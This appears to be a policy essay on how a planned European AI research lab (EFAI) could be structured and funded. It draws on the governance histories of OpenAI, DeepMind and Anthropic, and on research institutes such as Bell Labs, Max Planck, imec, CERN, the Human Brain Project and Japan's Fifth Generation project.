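The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories and contractors run 16 of them, an arrangement that resembles EFAI's reported division of resources. Because the staff work for the contractor, civil service pay scales don't apply. The telephone company AT&T ran one of these labs, Sandia, for more than 40 years without profit or fee. European states could keep their supercomputers and contract a non-profit to run the research, but each contract renewal would give the governments a chance to demand different research.

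If EFAI is to open in the second quarter of 2027, a treaty could not be ready in time, and a joint undertaking would be ready only if the legal work began well before the launch. A company or foundation under one country's law therefore seems most likely, perhaps with a larger structure later. The founders would need to draft the first statutes carefully, because whoever gains control under them will have a say in any replacement.

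### What a company form leaves undecided

Germany faces a similar choice for its AI Safety and Security Institute, which will test advanced models. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND. Such a company is not bound by public pay agreements in the same way as an agency. But German rules normally prevent bodies that depend on federal money from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. A 2023 law lets SPRIND make its own exceptions for compelling reasons.

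The industry association Bitkom (2026) wants the cabinet to create the new institute's company quickly, but notes that the pay exemption requires a law. SPRIND waited four years for such a law. EFAI may avoid the problem if its salaries are privately funded, though more public funding could bring public pay limits.

The same law lets SPRIND carry 30% of its yearly federal money into later years. On a payment of €160 million, that would be €48 million, enough to postpone a large experiment without losing the funds. Computing time is harder to save, because GPU-hours left idle in December can't be used in March. EFAI would need an agreement with the supercomputing centres to use less time in one year and more in the next.

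Pralle and colleagues stress that none of these freedoms follows from the company form alone. As sole shareholder, the German government would appoint the institute's executive director and could issue instructions. That may suit an institute that advises the government, but a lab doing long-range research needs statutes that limit such instructions. Seven government shareholders would at least have to agree before issuing instructions.

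### What corporate partners may receive

EU state-aid law limits how governments can favour particular companies. Under the European Commission's 2022 framework for research aid, public money for independent research generally does not count as aid if the lab shares its results widely. Income from transferring knowledge must go back into the lab's main work. Commercial activities, such as renting out equipment, need separate accounts. These activities can remain outside the aid rules if they are closely tied to the research and use no more than 20% of the lab's capacity each year. For EFAI's computing time, the limit would be about 20 million GPU-hours.

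The framework also restricts what corporate backers can get in return. A company with decisive influence over a research organisation, for example as a shareholder, may not have preferential access to its results. In joint projects, a company that doesn't pay the full cost can receive rights in proportion to its contribution, or buy them at a market price. A separate rule lets companies that pay at least 10% of the investment in a research facility have better access to it, in proportion to what they paid. Since states own EFAI's machines, partners that fund salaries would not obviously qualify.

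A partner therefore has to choose between controlling EFAI and seeing its results early. This protection is useful but incomplete. If eight companies each hold a small share of the votes, perhaps none has decisive influence alone, even though the lab would close without their combined money. A director from one of these companies will also learn about promising work at board meetings, and no rule can take that knowledge away.

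### How OpenAI's safeguards failed

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. They promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. The non-distribution rule still held, but the funding commitment had failed because nobody was obliged to pay what they had pledged.

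In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control to raise investment. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The non-distribution rule did not prevent this, because a non-profit may own a company that pays other shareholders.

The cap on profit was too high to change investors' behaviour much. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before reaching it. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in less than four years.

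The OpenAI non-profit board's control failed its main test in November 2023. Four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this and no duty to increase shareholders' profits. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares campaigned against the decision, as TIME recounts, and Altman returned after five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. The board's legal power could not stop the staff and Microsoft, the company's main supplier of computing power, from rebuilding it elsewhere. The directors also explained their decision poorly, so a better-prepared board might have won.

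In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Investors had an interest in the change, and a SoftBank-led investment of up to $40 billion could have shrunk by half if OpenAI did not restructure. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025 it gave up the plan to end non-profit control, and that October it completed a different restructuring.

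The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. That financial safeguard failed completely, but outside supervision preserved some of the non-profit's control.

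The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI requires the company's directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. The critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions to the two states and considers this the most important. The Foundation also holds a special class of share. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the campaigner Bracy (2026) points out that this share would let the Foundation control the company's board even if it sold its entire 26% stake.

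The weakness now is that almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. After the restructuring, Transformer found only one exception, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Directors who need to restrain the company in the Foundation's interest would mostly be restraining themselves. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) lists a requirement that at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee chair, be off the company's board within a year. Kolter counts as one, so OpenAI had to find only one more.

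The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The comparison is a little harsh, because much of the wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes. The Foundation has also promised to spend $25 billion. Still, its wealth depends on the commercial success of the company it is meant to restrain.

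The pressure may increase if OpenAI goes public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Musk has lost a lawsuit accusing Altman of abandoning the original mission, so the two attorneys general are now the most important outside check.

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably say that a charity with $130 million could never have built its models, and that the Foundation is now very rich and still appoints the company's board. The first point also means that OpenAI's plans required more money than it could expect from donations. EFAI would face the same pressure if it tried to keep up with the largest commercial models. It will need investors less if it sticks to research at moderate scale.

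### DeepMind's failed bid and Anthropic's trust

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy after Google had already bought the London lab in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that their ideas had included a legal structure used by non-profits, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google's parent company owned it, paid for most of its work and had waived £1.1 billion of its debts in 2019. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI research teams.

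DeepMind completed its main work on AlphaFold without legal independence, so a patient owner can protect research for a long time. Because an owner can also lose patience, EFAI's researchers should get any promise of autonomy in writing before the lab depends on its partners' money.

Anthropic created its safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before becoming a very large company. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic but gain the power to elect most of its board. TIME reported in May 2024 that the trust elected one of five directors and would elect three by that November. Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees.

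The trust's power has limits. Directors it elects still have duties to shareholders, so Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was confident that they could not repeat what OpenAI's board did. A large enough majority of voting shareholders could also rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Amazon and Google had no voting shares in 2024, but Anthropic's planned share sale could change who makes up that majority.

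Anthropic's design may be more stable than OpenAI's was in 2023, but partly because it requires less of the directors. They can give weight to the public benefit, but outsiders can't easily force them to. Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate". Like Anthropic, EFAI could have trustees with no financial interest, and it could give them more power because it has no shareholders to satisfy.

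### Pressure from seven governments

Governments will make demands of EFAI, starting with where it is located, even though they won't ask it for dividends. In January 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the lab would launch in late March (*Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, 2026). In February, he reported that its funding, location and leadership were all undecided (*EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, 2026). A project that is undecided on all three so close to its launch is likely to be delayed, as this one was.

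German cities competed to host the country's AI Security Institute even though it is small. Proposals put its budget at €60–75 million a year, less than half of what EFAI's private partners have pledged. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* describes how Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken each presented its own strengths. The state of Saarland offered to help with the rent. The federal government chose Berlin for the first phase but left the second open, so Saarland is still competing. An early and final decision on EFAI's location would spare its director a lot of lobbying.

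A related demand is that each state should get back what it pays in. The European Space Agency (ESA) gives companies in each member country contracts roughly in proportion to that country's contribution. This helps persuade governments to pay, but it can direct work away from the best supplier. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing the practice out.

In AI, such a rule could rule out the most useful experiments. If a country provided 5% of EFAI's computing time and got the same share back for its own researchers, they would have 5 million GPU-hours a year, but one test near the scale of GPT-4 would take about 7 million. Every founder could receive a fair share, and still no team from the smaller countries could test an idea at that scale.

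Budgets and elections add another risk. Parliaments usually approve spending one year at a time, and Finland, France, Italy and Poland are all due to hold national elections by the end of 2027. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, believes that political support for the UK's AI Security Institute has weakened under the current government and that the institute "could be dismantled quickly". This claim is uncertain because Founders Pledge is raising money for the field and has an interest in making it, but public institutions often lose support when the politicians who championed them leave.

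Wanting sovereignty could also recreate the race that EFAI is supposed to avoid. At the close of the Paris conference where the lab was launched, President Macron told European leaders that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He was announcing separate projects by eight large European groups, but the same governments will judge EFAI. If they expect it to help Europe win, they will probably compare its models with American and Chinese ones every few months. The director could then face release-or-perish pressure even if the lab has no customers.

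### CFG's governance design

CFG accepts that governments will want influence and tries to limit it to large decisions. In its blueprint for a bigger European lab, a board with one political representative from each member state would appoint and replace the executive director and approve major decisions on scaling up or releasing models. The director would run daily operations and report to the board every quarter, and companies would only advise.

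Two other boards would advise the political one. One would check whether the lab was following its mission and publish parts of its audits. Its members would propose their own successors. The other would consist of independent experts on safety, scaling and release. CFG wants the members of both boards to rotate at different times, so that nobody can replace them all at once.

The political board's votes could partly follow each country's investment, with large majorities for major decisions and perhaps a Commission representative to break ties. Suppose half the votes are divided equally and half by contribution, with France and Germany each contributing 30% and the other five founders 8% each. France and Germany would each have about 22% of the votes, and the others about 11% each. If a decision needed two thirds of the votes, France and Germany could block it together, but neither could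 alone.

CFG argues against decisions by consensus because they are slow. But a state that loses a majority vote can still reduce the computing time it contributes at the next opportunity, so the decision may leave the lab with fewer chips. Weighted votes increase this risk, because small contributors have less reason to stay if the large countries usually prevail.

A more serious objection is that the protected people in this design mostly give advice, while the people with power are politicians who can dismiss the director. CFG responds that a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden political influence. This is a fair point, but open influence can also be harmful. Giving the director a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for stated reasons would protect the research better.

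The limited role for companies would also be hard to copy. CFG designed it for a lab funded largely by the EU and its member countries. EFAI's private partners provide most of its reported funding, so they will have influence even without votes. It might be safer to give them a few votes and publish how they vote.

CFG would reserve at least 25% of staff spending and computing for foundational research, because it expects that resources would otherwise shift toward quick results. That is far too little for a lab whose main purpose is fundamental research. CFG also suggests that the lab itself could sell access to its most dangerous models, and that member countries might share any income the research doesn't need. Governments would then have a financial reason to favour popular products, much as shareholders do.

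The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) describes the blueprint as a starting point based on five months of research. The programme behind it has since moved to a new organisation, Arq, according to *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*.

### Safeguards and what they cost

An asset lock requires a non-profit's property to keep serving its purpose, even if the organisation closes. German charitable tax law already requires this, and a charitable company that removes the lock from its statutes can owe tax going back ten years. EFAI's lock should cover model weights, patents and shares in spin-outs, and the lab should need an independent valuation before selling any of them. The drawback is that elected governments could not easily move these assets to a better use if the lab's purpose became outdated. A lock also can't stop employees from leaving, and employees' threat to leave decided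 the OpenAI dispute in 2023.

Staggered terms protect a board from sudden political change. If EFAI had nine directors serving six years each, with three seats changing every two years, funders would need between two and four years to replace a majority. Replacing a majority of incompetent directors would take just as long. A power to dismiss individual directors for serious misconduct would reduce this drawback, provided that disappointing results did not count as misconduct.

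Binding commitments would deal with the problem OpenAI had in its first years. CFG points to CERN, whose member states commit for at least seven years before they can withdraw. EFAI's funders could instead promise to give three years' notice before withdrawing. If the private partners lost confidence, they would still owe €480 million, a lot to spend on a lab that may be failing. The states should also specify in their promise how modern the chips will be, since CFG estimates that AI chips last only about four years on average.

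EFAI could stop any one funder from dominating by capping each funder at 10% of the votes and all companies together at 25%, with independent directors holding the balance. But those directors would be spending other people's money with little fear of losing their seats. Regular public reviews would help, as long as the reviewers judged how well the lab chose its research rather than how many products it produced.

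Someone outside the lab also needs the power to enforce these rules. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general preserved some non-profit control when the company and its investors wanted to end it. The founders could require a similar authority's approval before EFAI changes its purpose, sells a major asset or creates a commercial subsidiary. But a national authority would answer to the host country, giving that government more influence than the other six.

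## What research institutes outside AI show

Older research institutes have tried most of the arrangements open to EFAI. Six are useful to compare because each protected its researchers differently: Bell Labs, the Max Planck Society, imec, CERN, the Human Brain Project and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Most people consider the first four successes and the last two disappointments, although the last two had public funding for about ten years.

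### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

Bell Labs opened in 1925 as the research arm of AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Most of AT&T's local phone companies paid a levy on their revenue to fund research, and state regulators approved the levy, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). For almost 60 years, telephone customers therefore paid through their bills for the research that produced the transistor, the laser and information theory.

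Bell Labs had about 25,000 employees and a budget of $2 billion a year in the early 1980s, or roughly $7 billion in today's money, according to Gertner's *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026). But most of these people did development. The National Research Council cites a count of about 1,200 researchers in 1981, so perhaps one employee in twenty did research. With 200 researchers, EFAI would be about a sixth the size of that group, which makes Bell Labs a closer comparison than its total budget suggests.

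But the other 24,000 mattered a great deal. The physicist Arno Penzias, who won a Nobel Prize for work at Bell Labs, told Gertner that the lab was "a problem-rich environment". The telephone network kept producing difficult problems, and AT&T's own factories could make the solutions. In 1955, for example, Morris Tanenbaum built a silicon transistor from samples that the lab's metallurgists had prepared for him, and saw at once that it would be easy to manufacture.

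The researchers' freedom had limits. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky founded radio astronomy by tracing some of the static on radio calls to interstellar space. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, management barred him from pursuing the discovery because it lay outside the company's field. The lab later allowed such research, and Penzias won his Nobel Prize for radio astronomy he did there.

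The monopoly also had drawbacks for everyone else. AT&T long prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines and was slow to adopt some of its own inventions. Bell engineers first sketched a cellular phone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s, though regulators caused part of that delay.

The US government broke up the Bell monopoly in 1984, which ended the local companies' payments. Research that might not pay off within several years then became hard to justify, according to Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. The number of researchers in the former Bell companies still rose from 1,200 to about 1,920 by 1997 before falling, but their freedom to work on long-term problems declined over that period. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* describes how managers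 in the 1990s cut back fundamental science in favour of business objectives.

Society may still have gained from the break-up. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in the technologies Bell worked on with patents in similar technologies where Bell was not active. American inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year than the comparison would predict, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%. Bell itself filed about 24% fewer patents, but produced as many top patents as before. However, the study follows patents only to 1990, and patent counts are a poor measure of fundamental research because they leave out work published in papers, such as Claude Shannon's information theory.

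Public funding could give EFAI the steady income that a monopoly provides, without the harm. It can't provide the difficult practical questions that come from running a telephone network, so EFAI would have to find those elsewhere.

### How the Max Planck Society picks directors

The Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for fundamental research, protects individual scientists much more fully than Bell Labs did. It has more than 80 institutes and an annual budget of over €2 billion. Most of that budget is core funding from the federal government and the states, which have promised to raise this funding by 3% a year until 2030.

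The society chooses a scientist and then builds a department, or sometimes a whole institute, around that person. Directors pick their own topics and staff and usually stay until they retire. Outside scientists assess the work every two or three years. Their assessments can affect part of a director's budget but rarely lead to the director's removal. The society makes its hardest decisions when a director retires, because it can then close the department or give it to someone in another field.

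Long-term funding suits research that cannot be done quickly. In 1992 Reinhard Genzel's group at a Max Planck institute near Munich began tracking stars close to the centre of the galaxy. The most useful star takes 16 years to orbit once, so a three-year grant would have covered less than a fifth of its orbit. The measurements showed that the stars were circling an extremely heavy, compact object, almost certainly a black hole, and Genzel shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics.

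But he shared it with Andrea Ghez, whose team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked the same stars over much the same period. Ghez had a university post and raised money partly through ordinary research grants, so core funding made the discovery easier but wasn't necessary. The society's roughly 30 Nobel laureates since 1948 are also weak evidence for its funding model because, as with the Howard Hughes investigators who wrote top papers, it chose them for being already outstanding.

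The model gives directors security for decades, but most doctoral students and many other researchers have short contracts and depend on the director's goodwill. In 2018 one director resigned after staff complained of bullying.

EFAI could afford a small version. If it appointed ten directors and gave each €10 million and 6 million GPU-hours a year, it would still have €60 million for shared costs and 40 million GPU-hours for large experiments. The main risk would be the appointments. An AI researcher's speciality can go out of date in five years, so EFAI would probably want to appoint directors for seven or eight years instead of for life.

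### Imec and research that rivals share

Imec, a non-profit in the Belgian city of Leuven that develops methods for making computer chips, is the closest precedent for EFAI's dependence on companies. The government of Flanders founded it in 1984 with about €62 million and some 70 staff. Its income is now about €1 billion a year, roughly three quarters of it from companies.

Companies pay imec for pre-competitive research, which is work on problems they must all solve before they can compete on products. Rival chipmakers join the same programme, share its cost, send engineers to Leuven and receive the right to use the common results. A partner that wants results for itself can pay for a separate project.

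Industry-funded research can be long-term. In 2006 the Dutch company ASML shipped imec one of its first two prototype machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns on chips. Imec and its partners worked on the technique for about 13 years before chipmakers started using it in large-scale production, around 2019. They did this with industry money and without the kind of insulation that CFG recommends.

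The partners could wait because the chip industry had agreed for decades that it needed to print smaller features, and it published roadmaps with target sizes and dates. AI companies have no such agreement about what should replace the transformer. A programme at imec also needs paying members, so there is little room for an idea that no company wants yet. EFAI could use imec's approach to test AI models or make training more efficient, but it would be a poor way to fund the search for new architectures.

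Industry funding also exposes a lab to political disputes involving its partners. In 2015 imec formed a research company in Shanghai with Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the American firm Qualcomm. Imec has since cut back its work with Chinese companies as governments tightened controls on chip technology.

### Japan's ten-year bet on logic machines

The Fifth Generation project had the long horizon that EFAI's supporters want, and used it to pursue one technical idea. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the project in 1982 to build computers that could reason using logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The project also designed machines with many processors working at once to run these programs. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives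 the total cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. Japan's electronics firms opposed the project at first, according to *The Fifth Generation Computer Project, 1982–1991* (Fransman, 2009), but then lent engineers to ICOT, the new institute that ran it.

ICOT met its main technical target. When the project began, the best systems for Prolog, the leading logic programming language, made about 40,000 logical inferences a second. ICOT's final machine made over 100 million, though these were slightly simpler. The computer scientist David Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, called this an outstanding accomplishment. But ICOT had spent much of its effort on hardware, and by 1992 ordinary commercial processors had caught up with its earlier machines. Warren thought other commercial computers could come close to the newest one.

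According to Uchida (1994), *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, a ministry committee concluded that ICOT's results had academic value but were too far from the market for companies to use within a few years. The yearly budget fell from ¥7.2 billion in 1991 to ¥1.3 billion in 1993. ICOT gave its software away, spent two years adapting it to ordinary computers and closed in March 1995.

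Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story that attributed the project's disappointing results to Japan's ability to stay the course, usually a strength. Warren similarly objected that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases and hardware to deliver. But according to the project's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, its planners wrote the detailed plan for each of three stages at the end of the previous one, and set the budget according to results. Both descriptions could be accurate. The planners could change how they built a logic machine, but abandoning logic machines would have meant admitting that the project's premise was wrong.

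ICOT also had little choice of staff. Most of its researchers came from companies for about three years, and Warren understood that the institute could not hand-pick them. The arrangement's one advantage was that it spread knowledge to other organisations. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considers this the project's most important effect but doubts that the project can serve as a model.

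Whether the project failed depends on what it was for. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that its purpose was basic research for the international community, never industrial competitiveness. Warren judged it a considerable success, though he worked on logic programming himself and was sympathetic to it. The project failed the harder test of finding the route that AI later took, because most of the progress since has come from neural networks. Nobody could have been sure of that in 1982, but a lab that kept a fifth of its budget for rival approaches would at least have had people ready to switch.

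EFAI also has two purposes, so it risks the same kind of disagreement that the project had about its purpose. Politicians will probably judge EFAI by what European industry gets from it, even if its statutes define its purpose as fundamental research.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was one of two research flagships the EU launched in 2013. Its founder, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within ten years. Many neuroscientists thought this far-fetched. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, doubts it would have received its funding without such a goal, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

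The goal soon caused conflict. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter to the European Commission protesting that the project was badly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. An independent mediation committee recommended clearer goals and the return of the research on cognition. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-person executive committee with a larger group. The top management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

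The Human Brain Project received €607 million of the €1 billion it had been promised. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes all of it as EU funding, but Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million. The project's brochure, *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023), says the total includes contributions from partners, which supports the lower figure.

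Although the project ran for ten years, a research team could count on funding for only about two and a half years at a time, because the money came in four phases and laboratories competed for grants in each. Divided equally among the 155 institutions that took part, the €607 million total comes to about €390,000 a year each, enough for only a handful of researchers.

The results are better than the project's reputation. Its scientists mapped about 200 regions of the brain in three dimensions and built EBRAINS, an online platform with data and tools for brain research. They also developed computer models of individual patients' brains, and a trial with 356 people at 11 French hospitals is testing whether the models can make epilepsy surgery more successful. Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel that assessed the project for the Commission, count over 3,000 publications and 12 spin-outs, and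 call the results transformative. They report that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or adding data to it.

Such targets measure activity, but the critics were concerned with understanding the brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the protest letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because a project this large should achieve something that 155 separate grants could not. EBRAINS is the best candidate for such an achievement, but even its future was uncertain when the project ended in 2023.

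### CERN's treaty and its machine

CERN's member states agreed to fund an institution and left the discoveries to its physicists. Twelve countries founded it by treaty in 1954. In 2026 the members are contributing about CHF 1.23 billion, according to CERN's list of national shares. Germany pays 20.4% of that and Estonia 0.17%, yet each has one vote in the governing council.

Large contributors have more influence than this rule suggests. For example, CERN's finance committee could recommend the *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) only with the support of a majority of states that together paid at least 51% of the contributions. This requirement prevents small countries from outvoting those that pay most of the budget, and also prevents two or three big countries from deciding alone. EFAI could use the same double majority instead of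 the weighted votes CFG proposes.

The CERN Council plans far ahead. It says it approves each year's budget together with a five-year strategy and looks at a ten-year outlook, with advice from separate scientific and financial committees. The Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring, started up in 2008. Physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012, and it will run until the early 2040s, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*.

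Most of the physicists who use CERN's collider work for universities elsewhere, which pay and promote them. CERN therefore protects the collider much more than its users, and a young physicist there can have as insecure a career as any other.

The treaty also doesn't guarantee money for new projects. CERN wants to build a 91-kilometre successor to the collider. Feresin writes that the scientific case is settled but the funding is not (*Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, 2026). Riordan argues that a fragmenting world order makes the plan questionable and that CERN needs an alternative (*The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*, 2026).

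### A CERN for AI

European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years. The best-known campaigner is Cairne, a network of European AI laboratories. Hoos and Irgens, its chair and deputy chair, complain that the European Commission has borrowed the name for projects that have little in common with CERN. They list six attributes that Cairne credits for CERN's success:

1. A treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
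2. It is independent of industry and of any single country, and takes only public money.
3. Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
4. The funding is large and can support projects for decades.
5. People, money and equipment are concentrated in one place.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a while, then take what they have learned home.

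EFAI clearly lacks the financial ones, since its funding is mostly private and pledged for only five years. If Cairne is right, EFAI is another project with the wrong design.

But Cairne based the list on one successful organisation, and a single case can't show that these attributes caused the success. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has most of them. It rests on a treaty, uses public money and is building one huge machine in one place. It was supposed to start up in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034. One cause of the delay is that ITER's seven members contribute mostly in kind, with parts that their own industries build and that must then fit together. EFAI's seven states are also contributing in kind. Computing time is easier to combine than reactor parts, but supercomputers with different chips and software will cause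 some of the same trouble.

The label "CERN for AI" covers very different plans. A reply to the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count by the Simon Institute, which found 14 proposals and three existing projects that had used the label. They include a body to test models for safety and a project to build frontier models. Because of this variety, Brundage is unsure in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* whether to keep using the term. Even supporters who want a European research lab disagree about the role of the private sector. CFG's blueprint asks for deep private sector integration from the first day, while Cairne believes that private money would compromise decisions.

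Apart from these disagreements, AI differs from particle physics in four ways that matter for the comparison.

CERN has competed with other public laboratories, but particle physics has no commercial rivals. In AI, companies offer researchers five times their salary and have better equipment. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that a public AI lab would depend on companies for information about the most capable systems, and that being behind could make it a less attractive place to work. This is the most serious objection if the lab is meant to build or study leading models. It is weaker for research on new architectures, where the companies' models are less relevant.

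The collider also keeps its value for more than 30 years, whereas AI chips last about four by CFG's estimate, so an AI lab would have to replace its chips about eight times over the collider's life. Keeping 11,400 chips up to date would mean buying 2,850 a year. If each cost €35,000 with its share of servers and networking, the lab would spend about €100 million a year on them for as long as it existed. EFAI's members would therefore have to make repeatedly the kind of large decision that CERN's members can make once every few decades.

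Short-lived chips also have an advantage. Chatham House points out that AI hardware is modular, so a lab can start small and expand quickly. The lab can also change its plans, which CERN would be unable to do after digging a 91-kilometre tunnel.

The collider also gives countries a reason to stay in CERN, which would be difficult to reproduce at EFAI. A country that leaves CERN loses access to something it can't build or rent, whereas one that leaves EFAI can keep using its own chips. Membership of EFAI would be more valuable if the states gave their chips to the lab, or if the lab had something else that nobody could get elsewhere, such as a very good group of researchers.

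The last difference is the risk of misuse. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. This has been easy to honour because nobody can do much harm with a measurement of the Higgs boson. A capable AI model can help someone break into computer networks, and a thief can copy it in hours. Chatham House reports researchers' concerns that giving a central lab access to companies' models could make the models less secure, hurt the companies' business and let the models spread before adequate testing. Receiving thousands of visiting scientists, as CERN does, would make such leaks harder to prevent. CFG would divide its lab in two, with open programmes run jointly with universities and companies, and in-house teams for sensitive work. That is sensible, but visitors would see less of the most advanced research, and Cairne wants them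 to take that knowledge home.

CERN remains a good model for some of EFAI's rules, especially the long commitments and the double majority, but it is a poor guide to how an AI lab could keep its staff, equipment or secrets.

### What the successes and failures have in common

The six cases differ enormously in size. The amounts below are in the money of the time, and those for the Human Brain Project and the Fifth Generation are averages over the life of the project:

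| Institute | Who paid | Money per year | Horizon | Who chose the research | Main results | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell Labs | Telephone customers, through a levy | $2 billion (early 1980s) | Almost 60 years | Research managers | Transistor, laser, information theory | Lost its protected income in 1984 |
| Max Planck Society | German federal and state governments | Over €2 billion | Until a director retires | Directors | About 30 Nobel laureates | Directors' power over junior staff |
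| Imec | Flanders at first, then mostly companies | About €1 billion | Renewable contracts, since 1984 | Imec with its paying partners | Methods for several generations of chips | Little room for ideas no company wants |
| CERN | Member states | CHF 1.2 billion | Decades | A council, on scientists' advice | Higgs boson, World Wide Web | No settled funding for the next machine |
| Human Brain Project | The EU and partners | €61 million | Ten years, in four phases | A committee of three, later a larger board | Brain atlas, EBRAINS | A goal it could not reach, scattered work |
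| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | $38 million | 11 years, in three stages, plus two more | The ministry and ICOT's leaders | Parallel logic machines, free software | The market took another path |

The four successes share no single kind of insulation. Imec has little protection from the market, CERN's visiting physicists have ordinary careers, and managers at Bell Labs could stop a line of research that didn't suit the company. A long horizon for the institution comes closest to being a shared feature, but the Fifth Generation project had a fairly long one too.

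The institutes divide better by what their funders thought they were buying. AT&T paid for a better telephone network, CERN's members for a working laboratory, imec's partners for the next chip process and the German governments for good scientists. These institutes could all deliver something useful even when a particular idea failed. The Human Brain Project and the Fifth Generation project won funding by promising to reach a spectacular goal by a set date. When the goal proved too ambitious, or was no longer the right one, their leaders could not say so without undermining the case for the funding. EFAI would be in the same position if it promised a successor to the transformer within five years.

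Staffing is a weaker explanation for why some institutes succeeded and others didn't. CERN relies on people whom other institutions employ, so ICOT's borrowed engineers and the Human Brain Project's scattered laboratories may not explain those projects' problems. Perhaps borrowed staff work well only when they share a machine that they can't use anywhere else.

These patterns could easily be coincidences. If a feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the four successes from the two failures. Anyone who considers 30 unrelated features has a 61% chance of finding at least one that does. Historians of these institutes have considered many more than 30. The explanation about spectacular goals is more credible than most because participants and observers complained about the goals at the time, but six cases can't confirm it.

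### The institutes nobody remembers

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. People study Bell Labs and CERN because they succeeded, so their histories don't show how often the same arrangements failed. Suppose that 80 of 100 large research institutes have long-term funding and 20 do not, and that one in ten of each group becomes famous. Eight of the ten famous institutes will then have long-term funding. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that the funding caused their success, although institutes without it were just as likely to become famous. The two failures here aren't typical either, since they are known for having promised so much.

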